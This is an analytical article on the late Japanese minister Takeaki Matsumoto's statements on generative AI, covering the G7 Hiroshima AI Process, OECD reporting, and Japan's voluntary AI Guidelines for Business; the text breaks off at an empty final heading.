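# Takeaki Matsumoto's public statements on generative AI and Japan's soft-law approach

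## Who Matsumoto was and how he weighed the benefits and risks of generative AI

Takeaki Matsumoto (1959–2026) was a Japanese politician who headed the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC, 総務省) in 2023, when ChatGPT spread and Japan chaired the G7 group of advanced economies. ChatGPT, made by the US company OpenAI, is the best-known example of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. Matsumoto's public remarks on generative AI are mostly short and official, and stay close to the position of the government he served in. That government relied mainly on soft law, which consists of guidelines, principles and codes that tell people how to act but carry no legal penalty of their own. Hard law consists of statutes and regulations that the state can enforce.

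Matsumoto, a Tokyo native, worked at the Industrial Bank of Japan and then as secretary to his father, a politician who ran the Defense Agency. He entered the lower house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, in 2000 for the Democratic Party of Japan. He became foreign minister on 9 March 2011, two days before the great earthquake and tsunami, and served until that September. He left the party in 2015 and joined the Liberal Democratic Party in 2017. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida put him in charge of MIC twice, from 21 November 2022 to 13 September 2023 and from 14 December 2023 to 1 October 2024. According to Jiji Press (2026), *Ex-Japan Foreign Min. Takeaki Matsumoto Dies at 67*, he served nine terms, did not run in the February 2026 election because of failing health, and died of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis on 27 July 2026. He is a different person from Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister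 whose warning that Japan could become an "AI colony" appears in Stanciuc (2026), *Japan risks becoming an ‘AI colony’, its digital minister warns*.

MIC has an unusually wide remit. Matsumoto's *2023 MIC Minister’s New Year’s Greeting* lists local economies, elections, firefighting, information and communications, broadcasting, the post, evaluation of the public sector, and statistics. AI fell under information and communications. The ministry oversees the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), which researches machine translation. It also ran an expert panel on AI and society that was already at its 24th meeting in June 2023, as the title of 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第24回） ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第20回） 合同会議 議事概要* (2023) indicates. Still, AI was a very small part of the minister's job in January 2023. The greeting mentions it once, in a list of research topics, between quantum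 technology and space development.

### The press conference of 7 April 2023

At the end of March Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT on suspicion that OpenAI was collecting personal data illegally. The Japan Times reported that Matsumoto named two problems at a press conference on 7 April: the effect on society if people abuse AI, and the collection of personal data. He wanted Japan to lead the discussion in the G7 so that "analysis and verification can proceed under an international framework". In that report he does not call for a ban or a new law, or judge Italy's decision.

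Italy banned ChatGPT without waiting for an international framework, which makes the ban a fair test of Matsumoto's view. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, set out the regulator's terms for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to explain to people how it processes their data. It had to stop citing a contract with users as its legal ground for training on their data, and rely on their consent or on "legitimate interest" instead. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, get false statements about themselves corrected or erased and object to the use of their data. It also had to add an age check at sign-up, with a stricter system by the end of September. Most of this was due by 30 April. Fortune (2023) reported that on 28 April OpenAI said it had met the demands and that ChatGPT was available in Italy again.

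A single national regulator got OpenAI to make concrete changes in about four weeks, on one of the two risks Matsumoto had named. The G7's working group on generative AI did not hold its first meeting until 30 May.

Later events reflect less well on the Italian approach. Other European authorities opened their own investigations and agreed on a joint task force, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Italian ban on AI chatbot lifted*. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the charges included failing to carry out the public information campaign the Garante had ordered, so in the regulator's own view OpenAI had not fully complied. The Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. A commentary published the next day, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), interpreted this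 as overturning the substance of the decision. PPC Land (2026), writing after the court had released its full reasoning, found that the ruling rested almost entirely on one procedural point. The later account is probably more reliable, and if it is right, the judgment leaves open whether OpenAI broke the rules.

The episode shows that a country can achieve something on its own, but it would be unfair to read it as refuting Matsumoto, who is not on record as denying this. He said that countries should study the problem together, which is compatible with any of them enforcing its own law in the meantime. Italy was also not acting entirely alone, since the Garante was applying the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a law that all EU members share. Europe already had an international hard-law framework for this particular risk.

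### Development, use and regulation

Matsumoto gave a fuller statement on 11 May 2023, at the first meeting of the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議), the government's new expert panel on AI. The meeting lasted forty minutes, and the ministers submitted their remarks in writing because time was short. The council's published minutes are summaries, not transcripts, and translations from Japanese are the author's. According to the minutes, Matsumoto began by saying that, for new technologies in general, it was important to promote their development, promote their use and regulate them appropriately.

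Little of this was Matsumoto's own. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) had prepared a discussion paper for the meeting, *AIを巡る主な論点* ("Main issues concerning AI"), with three headings: use, concerns and risks, and development. Kishida told the same meeting that AI had both potential and risks and that Japan had to deal with both appropriately. Jiji Press led its report, *AI戦略会議が初会合 岸田首相「可能性とリスクに対応」* (2023), with that statement. Matsumoto added a set of tasks for his ministry.

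Matsumoto offered NICT's help with developing generative AI. The institute had led Japanese research on AI translation, and he thought its expertise and large stock of Japanese-language data could be useful. The data matter because language models learn from text, and, as one council member observed later that month, training sets contain more English than Japanese. The idea was still under consideration on 8 September 2023, five days before he first left the ministry, when the agenda in AI戦略会議's minutes included an item on giving developers access to language data for training.

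Matsumoto made two promises about the use of AI. MIC, which had experience teaching digital skills, would develop materials by the end of the fiscal year in March 2024 to help the whole population use AI appropriately. It would also try out generative AI in its own work, within the government's rules. Arab News Japan reported that ministries had agreed in April to keep confidential information out of chatbots.

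In the statement, Matsumoto mentions only the G7's agreement to discuss regulation and to make national rules work together, and he proposes no domestic rule. Regulation is the only one of his three aims that came with a negotiation rather than work for MIC.

Returning to the trials, he said, "With a new technology, I want to start by trying it out," according to AI戦略会議's minutes of 26 June 2023. The ministry would first use the tool to draft minutes of meetings that had been open to the public, and would extend the trial as it reached agreements with the companies providing the service. This was a sensible place to begin, because a leak would do no harm and anyone who attended could spot a mistake. But a trial of this kind mostly shows whether the tool saves clerks time. The ministry could learn very little from it about the two risks he had named in April, since nobody abuses a minute-taking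 program to mislead the public and the ministry had deliberately kept sensitive data out of it.

Official use has advanced considerably since then. In May 2026, Hisashi Matsumoto told the upper house that Gennai, the government's in-house generative AI system, had drafted the answer he was giving, according to Digital Today. It is unclear whether the MIC trial contributed to this.

### The argument for Japanese basic research

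At the council's second meeting Matsumoto went beyond listing aims and gave an argument. Drawn out from AI戦略会議's minutes of 26 May 2023, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Generative AI has an extremely wide range of uses.
2. Whether a country understands generative AI itself may therefore have a large effect on its competitiveness in other fields.
3. To gain that understanding, a country needs its own capacity for basic AI research and development.
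4. So Japan needs that capacity.

(He made the first point while explaining why existing guidelines needed revision, but the second leans on it too.)

The first premise is hard to dispute. He hedged the second with a "may", and it was a common worry in the government at the time. The Cabinet Office paper had also warned that slow AI development could hurt the industries that use AI. The argument could fail at the third premise, because a hospital or a bank can presumably make good use of a foreign model even if no one in the country knows how to train one. One of the council's experts had conceded on 11 May that Japanese companies could build adequate services on foreign firms' models in the short term, but said that Japan needed a good Japanese-language model of its own in the long term.

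The best support for the third premise came from the same 11 May discussion and concerns regulation more than competitiveness. An expert said that many things about these systems become clear only to those who build them, and that a country that writes safety standards for a black box it observes only from outside may hamper both the technology and business. The suggested remedy was to build at least one model in Japan on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The Cabinet Office's chart put the models of two Japanese companies, rinna and ABEJA, at 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters. The regulatory argument seems a stronger reason than Matsumoto's for a ministry that was about to rewrite its AI guidelines.

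Another expert warned that if the state planned a project now, obtained a budget and started work, the field would probably look completely different a year or two later. That counts against building a single large government model, but hardly against Matsumoto's proposal to provide computing power and data for others to work with.

Three years later, Japan still trailed other advanced economies and even some smaller ones in AI development, and the gap was growing every year, according to the government's own assessment, which Stanciuc reported in June 2026. This doesn't show that Matsumoto was wrong about what Japan needed, but if his second premise is true, Japan's position is even worse.

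### Kono and Takaichi

Two other ministers spoke just before Matsumoto on 26 May, and the contrast gives some idea of where he stood in the cabinet.

Sanae Takaichi, who was responsible for science and technology policy and for economic security, assumed that people keep using a technology once it is released. She expected benefits in industry, education, research and medicine, and wanted Japan to develop good generative AI. But most of the specifics she gave were harms: leaks of sensitive technical information, risks to personal data and intellectual property, and fake video and audio that could cause disorder and damage democracy. Taro Kono, the digital minister, worried more about excessive caution. He accepted that disinformation called for a response, but warned that a country that looks only at the risks and becomes needlessly timid will close off what AI can do. He was also the keenest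 on official use. In a June interview, reported in Arab News Japan's *Generative AI use by govt staff has “big benefit”* (2023), he expected a great benefit in government offices if they handled learning data carefully.

Matsumoto said that day that handling the risks of generative AI while promoting its use was important but not easy. He spent the rest of his time on how to do it, discussing the G7 talks, guidelines that developers, providers and users could each understand, and the research capacity described above. He did not name a particular harm or warn against being too cautious.

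These were brief opening remarks, and each minister was speaking for a department, so they support only limited conclusions. Takaichi said she was raising the leaks as economic security minister, and Matsumoto's ministry was running the G7 talks. All three ministers wanted Japan to build AI and to respond to its risks.

### When the aims conflict

An obvious objection to "all three are important" is that it gives no guidance when the aims conflict. In Italy, protecting personal data meant that people could not use ChatGPT for four weeks. A Japanese case arose in 2026 over a bill that would let AI developers use medical and criminal records without each person's consent. Hisashi Matsumoto was defending this bill when he spoke of an AI colony. Supporters can appeal to development and opponents to appropriate regulation, and Takeaki Matsumoto's statement of 11 May does not settle the dispute.

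An expert at that first meeting argued that a reasonable hard law, aimed at serious risks such as human rights violations, can make business more predictable and leave everyone better off. If so, the aims conflict less often than people suppose. That is plausible for some rules, but the aims still conflict in the records bill, where developers gain because a protection is dropped.

Members of the council offered tests that could settle a case, even if people disagree with them, so the brevity of a page of opening remarks only partly excuses the lack of a ranking. On 26 May one member proposed the least regulation that would hold down the harms and maximise the welfare of society as a whole. Another wanted the government to ask first whether existing law already covered a problem, then which uses of AI were really high-risk, and how it would enforce any new rule.

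In the trial at MIC, the one conflict of this kind that Matsumoto handled himself, confidentiality took priority over use. Staff could use the tool only where no confidential information was at risk, though that restriction followed from a rule the ministries had agreed together. He came closest to a general answer in a speech to 128 new MIC staff on 1 April 2024 (総務省, *総務大臣訓示*, 2024). He told them that officials were responsible for making sure a policy was fair, effective and soundly reasoned, but that the right to decide belonged to politicians because voters had elected them. On that view, elected politicians rank the aims case by case. However, he was describing public service in general and did not apply the idea to AI.

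## Making national AI rules work together: his statements in the G7

If each country's elected politicians rank those aims for themselves, their AI rules will differ. Matsumoto wanted these rules to be interoperable, meaning that they could work together without being identical.

Suppose Japan and France both want developers to test a chatbot for dangerous advice before releasing it. With identical rules, both countries would require the same test and pass mark. With mutual recognition, the tests could differ, but France would accept a Japanese inspector's certificate in place of its own check. Interoperability includes mutual recognition, but also much weaker arrangements. For example, the two countries might agree only on what counts as dangerous advice and how to describe a test. A developer could then send much the same paperwork to both, but each regulator would still make its own decision.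 Nearly everything the G7 agreed in Matsumoto's time is of this weaker kind.

### Takasaki, April 2023

The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April 2023, three weeks after the press conference where Matsumoto asked for an international framework. He co-chaired the meeting with Kono and Yasutoshi Nishimura, who headed the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). AI was one of six themes. In a message before the meeting, Matsumoto (2023) had said the ministers would discuss "interoperability for AI governance, which varies by country and region", and how companies could help to write technical standards.

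In the declaration they adopted on the second day, the G7 ministers (2023) stressed the importance of interoperability between AI governance frameworks. They also recognised that members might use different approaches and policy instruments to reach the shared goal of trustworthy AI.

The wording came out of a dispute, according to a Yomiuri Shimbun report carried by Asia News Network (2023). The newspaper had obtained drafts from mid-April in which the G7 would aim for consistent AI rules. Its unnamed sources said the European side strongly resisted, apparently fearing that Japan and the United States, both wary of regulation, would hold back the strict rules the EU was preparing. A phrase about assessing AI models under common standards also disappeared. The EU wanted to treat talks between governments on AI rules as a long-term goal, and the ministers settled on "interoperability" at Japan's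 initiative. Matsumoto's message suggests that Japan had planned to use the word anyway, but if the report is right, it also replaced more ambitious wording.

In the one-page action plan attached to the declaration, the G7 ministers resolved to make international technical standards for AI better known, help more people take part in writing them, and encourage their use. They would try to hold a workshop on risk assessment, auditing and "potential certification schemes". They would also work with several international bodies on ways to measure trustworthiness. One of these was the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that had issued a set of AI principles in 2019. The ministers wanted developing countries to adopt those principles too.

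The plan does not oblige any member to change a law or to accept another member's checks. Certification is the item most likely to lead to mutual recognition, and the ministers only undertook to try to discuss it. It is also somewhat unclear what they meant to connect. In 内閣府's *G７デジタル・技術大臣会合の閣僚宣言における「責任あるAIとAIガバナンス」 のポイント*, a one-page summary, the plan's English title refers to interoperability between "AI governance frameworks". The annex's own title refers to "tools for trustworthy AI", although its text also mentions governance frameworks. Tools are easier to make interoperable, since two countries can use the same auditing method even if their laws otherwise have little in common.

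The ministers also agreed to create a forum for G7 talks on generative AI, which turned out to matter more than the action plan. The forum was to cover governance, copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. At the chairs' press conference, Matsumoto said that the G7 should speed up its discussions, show its intended direction and send a strong message, according to 総務省's *G7デジタル・技術大臣会合/G7広島サミット* (2023).

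### The Hiroshima AI Process

At their summit in Hiroshima three weeks later, the G7 leaders told the ministers to set up the forum, as the Hiroshima AI Process, before the end of the year. Matsumoto announced on 26 May that a working group of officials would first meet on 30 May. He said the group would consult the OECD and hoped to have suggestions for the leaders by the end of the year (Komiya, 2023, *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*).

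Matsumoto described the next steps to the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議) on 26 June, according to its minutes. At the working group, Japan had given the other members a summary of the council's list of issues as a basis for discussion. Afterwards it sent them a questionnaire about each country's views on generative AI. Japan had to answer it too, and Matsumoto asked the experts to help. Since Japan supplied both the summary and the questions, it probably had considerable influence over what the G7 discussed. One expert warned that day that Japan might find it hard to coordinate with other countries if its guidelines leaned too far towards using AI.

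On 7 September Matsumoto chaired an online meeting of ministers that lasted an hour. They agreed on an outline of principles for developers of advanced AI, which has ten points in 内閣府's summary:

- take suitable safety measures and consider risks to society before releasing a system
- look for and reduce weaknesses after release
- publish what a model can and cannot do, and what it is suitable for
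- share information with governments, civil society and researchers
- draw up and disclose plans for managing risk, including privacy policies
- invest in security, including against insiders
- develop watermarks or other ways for users to recognise AI output
- give priority to research that reduces risks
- give priority to systems that address problems such as the climate crisis
- promote international technical standards

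The ministers planned to turn this outline into principles and a code of conduct for developers and present them to the leaders. They also wanted principles for everyone involved with AI, including users, by the end of the year.

Matsumoto reported to the AI戦略会議 (AI Strategy Council) the next day. According to its minutes, he said it was significant that the ministers had been able to list fairly detailed items, and he expected the principles and the code to help secure interoperability. He also said that G7 members shared values such as freedom, democracy and human rights, and had agreed to stand together and reach a firm conclusion so that the guidance could spread to other countries.

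He left office five days later, before the work was finished. Junji Suzuki was minister on 30 October 2023, when the G7 leaders welcomed the principles and the code for developers (G7, 2023). Suzuki chaired the 1 December meeting, where ministers extended the principles to everyone involved with AI and added a principle on digital literacy.

According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), the developers' list had grown to eleven points by October. Under the new point, developers should take appropriate measures over the data they put into their systems and protect personal data and intellectual property. The ministers had listed privacy among their shared risks in September, but the summary of the outline Matsumoto negotiated mentions it only as a policy that developers should write and publish. The final text therefore addresses his April concern about personal data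 better than the September version did.

After Matsumoto's opening remarks at the council on 8 September, experts raised the harder problem of enforcement. One asked who would check that developers kept to a code of conduct, and pointed out that countries joining the Council of Europe's planned AI treaty might need an independent supervisory body. Another expected the debate to move on to what the state would do when companies failed to meet their responsibilities. The G7's answer in December was to work on a monitoring tool, which the OECD then built.

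### What companies report

The OECD launched its reporting framework in February 2025. Organisations answer a standard set of questions about how their practices compare with the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the initial 19 organisations, which included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school.

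A simpler second version followed on 28 May 2026. It has different questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI, and it is meant to attract smaller companies. By then, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (OECD, 2026). The total is larger than before, but it does not include Google and Anthropic, two of the most important developers. They may well report again, since the OECD accepts reports at any time. Meta is on neither the first list nor this one.

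The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* provides for only light checks. Staff will verify that an organisation is based in an eligible place, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they will not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation found to have acted against its own report, but a listing does not certify compliance with the code. The framework therefore only partly answers the expert's question of September 2023. Outsiders can now compare what companies have put on record more easily than before, but someone other than the OECD has to find out whether it is accurate.

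### The Friends Group

Matsumoto also measured progress by the number of countries that supported the process. On 22 May 2024, after returning to his old post, he told the council that Kishida had launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group with 49 countries and regions at an OECD meeting earlier that month. He said he had personally felt considerable appreciation and support there, according to the minutes of AI戦略会議 (2024). He also said that Japan had led a revision of the OECD's AI principles to reflect the results of the Hiroshima process, and he wanted more countries to join the group.

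The group had grown to 66 members by March 2026, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). Most of the original 49 belonged to the OECD, as CFISS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* noted, so many had already accepted similar principles. Ministers from Cambodia, Laos and Malaysia, which are outside the OECD, attended the 2026 meeting in Tokyo. Their participation is closer to what Matsumoto had in mind when he spoke of spreading the guidance.

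However, a country joins by supporting the "spirit" of the process, and everything in the group's 2026 action plan is optional. Only 34 of the 66 members attended the Tokyo meeting. A government can belong without changing any of its rules, so the group's size is good evidence of diplomatic success but not of interoperability.

The G7 has also kept to non-binding statements. After its digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026, the chair issued a statement on the safety of the most advanced AI that included the option of setting up a specialist high-level group, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

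### One model in Japan and the EU

Matsumoto gave his briefest explanation of why countries must coordinate on AI on 22 May 2024. He said that the digital field has no borders and so needs interoperability, and that AI is the key to that field. Combined with his remarks of September 2023, the fuller argument is that a digital service that crosses borders comes under several countries' rules at once, so those rules have to fit together. Because the G7's members share basic values, he argued, they should write common guidance and then persuade other countries to adopt it. A brochure from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) gives much the same argument, starting from the harms: anyone can use AI over the internet from anywhere, so the problems it causes cross borders too. The argument is therefore probably as much the ministry's as his own.

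The starting point is sound, but the argument is weak where it relies on voluntary guidance to make rules compatible. Guidance can bring two laws closer only if legislators act on it, and shared values don't guarantee that they will. Those values had not prevented the quarrel in Takasaki, and in 2024, under Italy's chairmanship, the G7 ministers repeated that members' approaches might vary.

A Japanese company that offers the same general-purpose model in Japan and the EU can follow the Hiroshima code in Japan and report to the OECD, but in the EU it must also comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Article 53 of the Act requires providers of such models to keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A company that takes the code seriously will already have some of this material, since the code also covers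 a model's limits, risk management and intellectual property. But it must still meet every duty in the Act, and its OECD listing does not prove that it has. Under mutual recognition, the EU could accept a check done in Japan, but the Takasaki declaration, the action plan and the Hiroshima code contain no such arrangement.

So the two sets of rules are compatible in the sense that the company can follow both. Almost any voluntary code would meet such a weak standard, because a company can drop any part of the code that conflicts with a law.

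Critics can fairly object that this lets the stricter law, the EU's AI Act, prevail wherever it differs from the code. If keeping two versions of a model is expensive, the company may build to the EU's requirements everywhere, and European legislators will have shaped a product for Japanese users who never voted for them. The reported quarrel in Takasaki strengthens the objection, since Europe seems to have accepted interoperability because it could keep its own law. Matsumoto does not address this problem in his statements to the council. On 22 May 2024, Takaichi told the meeting that the EU's AI law had passed the day before. Matsumoto spoke next and called for interoperability without mentioning the law.

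The objection is correct about legal force, but it is less convincing as a criticism of Matsumoto, because the AI Act would apply in Europe whether or not the G7 had written a code. The alternative, a common binding rule, would have required either Europe to loosen its plans or Japan to tighten its own, and in April 2023 the ministers could not even agree to aim for consistent rules. The useful comparison is therefore between the Act with a shared code and the Act without one.

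Supporters of Matsumoto's approach can reasonably reply that if countries use the same terms and ask for similar information, a company can assess a risk once and reuse most of the write-up. The OECD (2026) says it has aligned its reporting framework with several risk management systems to promote interoperability. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, participants at a February 2026 event in New Delhi, hosted by the OECD, MIC, Infosys and Microsoft, discussed how voluntary reporting could complement national policies and help them converge on safety and rights.

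This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the organisations that run or use the scheme, and when the OECD launched the second version, it gave no figure for the work saved. For a company that already has to comply with the AI Act, the voluntary report is at first an extra document. It saves work only if regulators or customers elsewhere accept the same text, and the saving should grow as more countries accept it. This is the best practical reason to enlarge the Friends Group, as Matsumoto wants, but it holds only if the group's members write the shared terms into their own rules.

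## Voluntary guidelines for business: what his ministry and METI wrote

Japan put the shared terms of the Hiroshima process into its own guidance rather than law. MIC and METI included them in the AI Guidelines for Business, which they published on 19 April 2024, four months after Matsumoto returned to office.

### Three guidelines become one

Japan already had three sets of AI guidelines when ChatGPT appeared. According to *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, by METI official 飯野 (2024), MIC issued principles for AI research and development in July 2017 and for the use of AI in August 2019, and version 1.1 of METI's guidelines dates from January 2022. METI's guidelines set goals for companies and gave hypothetical examples of how companies could organise themselves to meet such principles.

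According to the minutes of the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議), a member said on 26 May 2023 that these texts had focused on AI that recognises or predicts things, and so stressed fairness, privacy and human oversight. For systems that converse, the member wanted the guidelines to cover human dignity, emotional manipulation and people's dependence on machines more fully.

Matsumoto himself gave a more general reason at that meeting. He said the guidelines had to suit the very wide range of uses he saw for generative AI and give developers, providers and users the information each needed.

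Matsumoto spoke of revising the guidelines, not of merging them. Takaichi asked for a merger at the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議) on 26 June. She said each ministry was writing guidelines for its own field, and she wanted MIC and METI to update the most basic ones and, if possible, combine them into something every ministry and business could easily consult. According to the minutes, Makoto Nagamine, a parliamentary vice-minister at METI, told the meeting that the two ministries were already working on a unified text. The idea therefore probably predates her request, but the minutes don't show that it was Matsumoto's.

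### Drafting, with and without Matsumoto

The council saw an outline on 8 September 2023. It divided businesses into five categories, according to whether they write AI algorithms, train models, build AI into systems, run services with it or use it at work. Some of the proposed duties were strongly worded, for example that no business was to supply or use AI likely to encourage human rights abuses, terrorism or crime. The drafters left the hardest questions open, including whether to call for outside audits, publication of training data and labels on services that use AI.

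Matsumoto told the council that day that the drafters would follow the international debate closely and consider the nuance of the wording in English (AI戦略会議's minutes). This mattered in practice because he wanted foreign governments and companies to recognise Japan's terms. The outline used the Japanese word 説明責任, literally "responsibility to explain", but the published guidelines use アカウンタビリティ, the English word "accountability" in Japanese script. The English word usually covers answering for the consequences as well as explaining them. It is unclear whether his remark led to the change. The English edition, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), is still a provisional translation that refers readers to the Japanese for accuracy.

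Work continued after he left office that month. Each ministry had its own panel of experts, and METI hired a consultancy to run its panel and the working group under it, according to ボストン コンサルティング グループ's *令和5年度 デジタル取引環境整備事業* (2024). By 21 December, a week after Matsumoto's return, MIC and METI had a full draft with three categories of business instead of five, and a short main text with a detailed appendix. Most of this redesign must have happened under his successor, Suzuki.

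Matsumoto was in office during the public consultation, which ran from 20 January to 19 February 2024 and drew 3,947 comments (MIC's *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the “(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business”* (2024)). Individuals sent 3,506 of them, and 47 organisations sent the other 441. The organisations listed in the ministries' reply include Google, Microsoft's Japanese arm, the business federation Keidanren, publishers and an association for animated film. The two panels discussed the results together on 14 March, and the ministries published version 1.0 on 19 April, about a month later than planned (METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024)).

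### What the guidelines contain

The guidelines address three kinds of business, which MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) defines as follows:

- **AI developers** develop AI systems, or do research on AI.
- **AI providers** build AI into a product, service or business process and supply it to others.
- **AI business users** use AI systems or services in their work.

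One company can belong to more than one group. The guidelines cover public bodies as well as companies, but not private individuals or those who only supply data.

Ten principles apply to all three groups. Every organisation should pursue the first seven itself: a human-centred approach, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. It should work with the rest of society on the other three, which are education, fair competition and innovation. Separate chapters set out each group's own tasks. Businesses involved with the most advanced AI should also follow the Hiroshima principles, and those that develop it should follow the Hiroshima code.

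The main text covers why a business should act and what it should do, and the appendix covers how, with a checklist and worksheets. A company is meant to match its effort to the risk, meaning the severity and likelihood of harm. Managers analyse the risks, set goals, design controls, run them and evaluate the results, then repeat the cycle as circumstances change. The guidelines are voluntary. The ministries describe them as "one of their references" for businesses, and accept that a company's resources limit what it can do.

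### A hotel chatbot

Suppose a software firm builds a chatbot for a hotel chain, using a language model it rents from another company. The model's maker is the developer, the software firm is the provider and the hotel chain is the business user.

The firm would start with the risks. A wrong answer about nuts in a dish could kill a guest, so questions about allergies need far more care than questions about breakfast times, where a mistake is only annoying. The firm might make the chatbot pass allergy questions to the staff.

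Before launch, the firm should use the model only as its maker intended and check how conditions at the hotel differ from what the maker expected. It should look for bias in any hotel documents the chatbot uses, restrict access to personal data and keep a written description of the system. After launch, it should tell the hotel about the chatbot's risks and failures and provide terms of service and a privacy policy. It should also deal with new security weaknesses and check periodically that the hotel is using the chatbot properly. The hotel should stay within the agreed uses, not enter personal data improperly and work with the firm to answer guests' enquiries.

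The firm's role depends on what it does to the model. If it trains the model further on the hotel's past conversations, it becomes a developer as well, and has to consider whether it may use those conversations and whether they are biased. If the chatbot only looks up hotel documents when it answers, the firm remains only a provider. Developers are responsible for adjusting the model itself to behave as people intend, and providers are responsible for the filters and safe instructions around it (MIC and METI's summary of the 2026 changes).

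The list is useful for a firm that has never thought about the subject, but it doesn't set a limit on wrong answers or define "periodically". This vagueness follows partly from Matsumoto's reason for revising the guidelines, since a text that has to suit hotel chatbots, medical software and factory robots can hardly set an error rate for each.

### The 2025 and 2026 revisions

The ministries call the guidelines a "living document". Nagano, a METI official, said in July 2025 that the ministries produced a new version about once or twice a year, without a fixed schedule. According to Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025), a law firm, version 1.01 appeared on 22 November 2024, and version 1.1 updated what businesses should consider when they develop, provide and use AI. 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版） 概要* (2025) dates version 1.1 to 28 March 2025 and shows that the ministries kept the basic structure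 of three groups, a main text and an appendix.

Version 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026 and was still the latest in August, according to One Asia Lawyers Group. Its main addition concerns AI agents, which the ministries define as AI systems that sense their surroundings and act autonomously to achieve a particular goal. They also added physical AI, such as robots that move around on their own. The new risks include unintended actions, leaks of internal data through connected systems, and more points to attack. The suggested remedies, mostly familiar from computer security, are to give an agent as few permissions and as little data as possible, have a person approve important steps, and review the record of what the agent did.

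Under one unusually specific addition, developers should know that the reasons a language model gives for a decision are plausible text, not an explanation of how it reached the decision. Someone auditing an agent could easily mistake those reasons for an explanation.

The revisers also moved discriminatory output from the technical risks to the ethical and legal ones, because technology alone can't determine whether a result is discriminatory. They clarified the borderline roles in the chatbot example, which companies had found confusing.

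The guidelines still lagged behind business. In MIC's survey of October and November 2025, a third of respondents said their departments already developed, provided or used advanced AI, a category that included both agents and models that handle several kinds of media. The guidelines did not define an agent until March 2026. A statute would probably have taken longer to change, but yearly revision is not especially fast for this technology.

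At METI's panel on 5 March 2026, a member objected that the main text mentioned only security measures that were "reasonable" given the technology of the time, and wanted it to include concrete steps, such as running an agent in an isolated environment. Another member wanted a basic explanation of how responsibility is divided between agents and people. The outline of version 1.2, published later that month, still has the general wording on security.

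### What each ministry did

The two ministries described their work to the council in overlapping terms. On 8 September 2023, Matsumoto connected the guidelines with interoperability and with letting people in Japan develop, provide and use generative AI with confidence. Shinichi Nakatani, METI's state minister, put more weight on industrial competitiveness and on moving quickly. He wanted a text that the various parties would accept and that would also fit the Hiroshima talks.

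In May 2024 both ministries told the council they were promoting the finished guidelines. Matsumoto said MIC was publicizing them to businesses in Japan and abroad and had asked other ministries to help. Taku Ishii, speaking for METI, talked about balancing innovation and discipline and helping every business use AI in a way that suited the risk (AI戦略会議 minutes).

MIC's two older guidelines contributed principles for developing and using AI, and METI's supplied the structure for the chapter on how a company governs itself. For the 2026 revision, MIC's panel covered new technology and risks, while METI's covered the three roles and the definitions of terms. MIC prepared a chatbot to help readers find the right passage, and METI prepared a manual for beginners. Neither panel's listed tasks included checking whether companies follow the guidelines.

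### Who checks, and what follows a failure

Members of the council, unnamed in the minutes, had raised that problem on 8 September 2023. One asked who would monitor compliance with a code of conduct, and wanted the government to design a system for making the guidelines work alongside the guidelines themselves. Another asked what the state would do about a business that failed in its responsibilities. This member was attending a conference in France, where Europeans had responded to a talk on AI by asking who was responsible and whether anyone should use AI that way. A third thought the guidelines would be easier to use if they covered what happens when a business can't follow them.

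Another member said that companies can't easily alter AI once it is inside a product, so if it kills someone, investigators need to be able to trace which AI the product contained and what it did. The member added that such records would also protect the reputation of Japanese goods.

One member preferred guidance to more enforcement, saying that many people in fields that AI could transform avoided it for fear of a public backlash. The member said simple guidance that a particular use was acceptable would help them more than regulation. This is a good argument for having guidelines, but it doesn't rebut the case for more enforcement, because the companies that need checking are not the ones looking for reassurance.

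Hideki Murai, the prime minister's adviser who led the government's AI strategy team, replied that it would work on making the contents more concrete and consider ways to secure compliance, but he did not name an enforcement body or a sanction. In May 2024 Takaichi reported that the Cabinet Office had studied foreign law and how guidelines are enforced in important fields such as finance, transport and medicine. A member then suggested pairing soft law with incentives, so companies could see what they would gain from following it.

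Under version 1.2, businesses still mainly check their own compliance. They should keep records and explain their compliance to those affected, within reason. The 2023 outline noted that a business that breaks an existing law can be punished, so the state can act where a failure also breaches, for example, the law on personal data. Customers can also press businesses to comply. Some companies told MIC that they used the guidelines when reviewing contracts, and vendors reported that clients had asked them to comply. At least one vendor worried that those clients were treating the text as rules to obey to the letter.

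### How many companies use them

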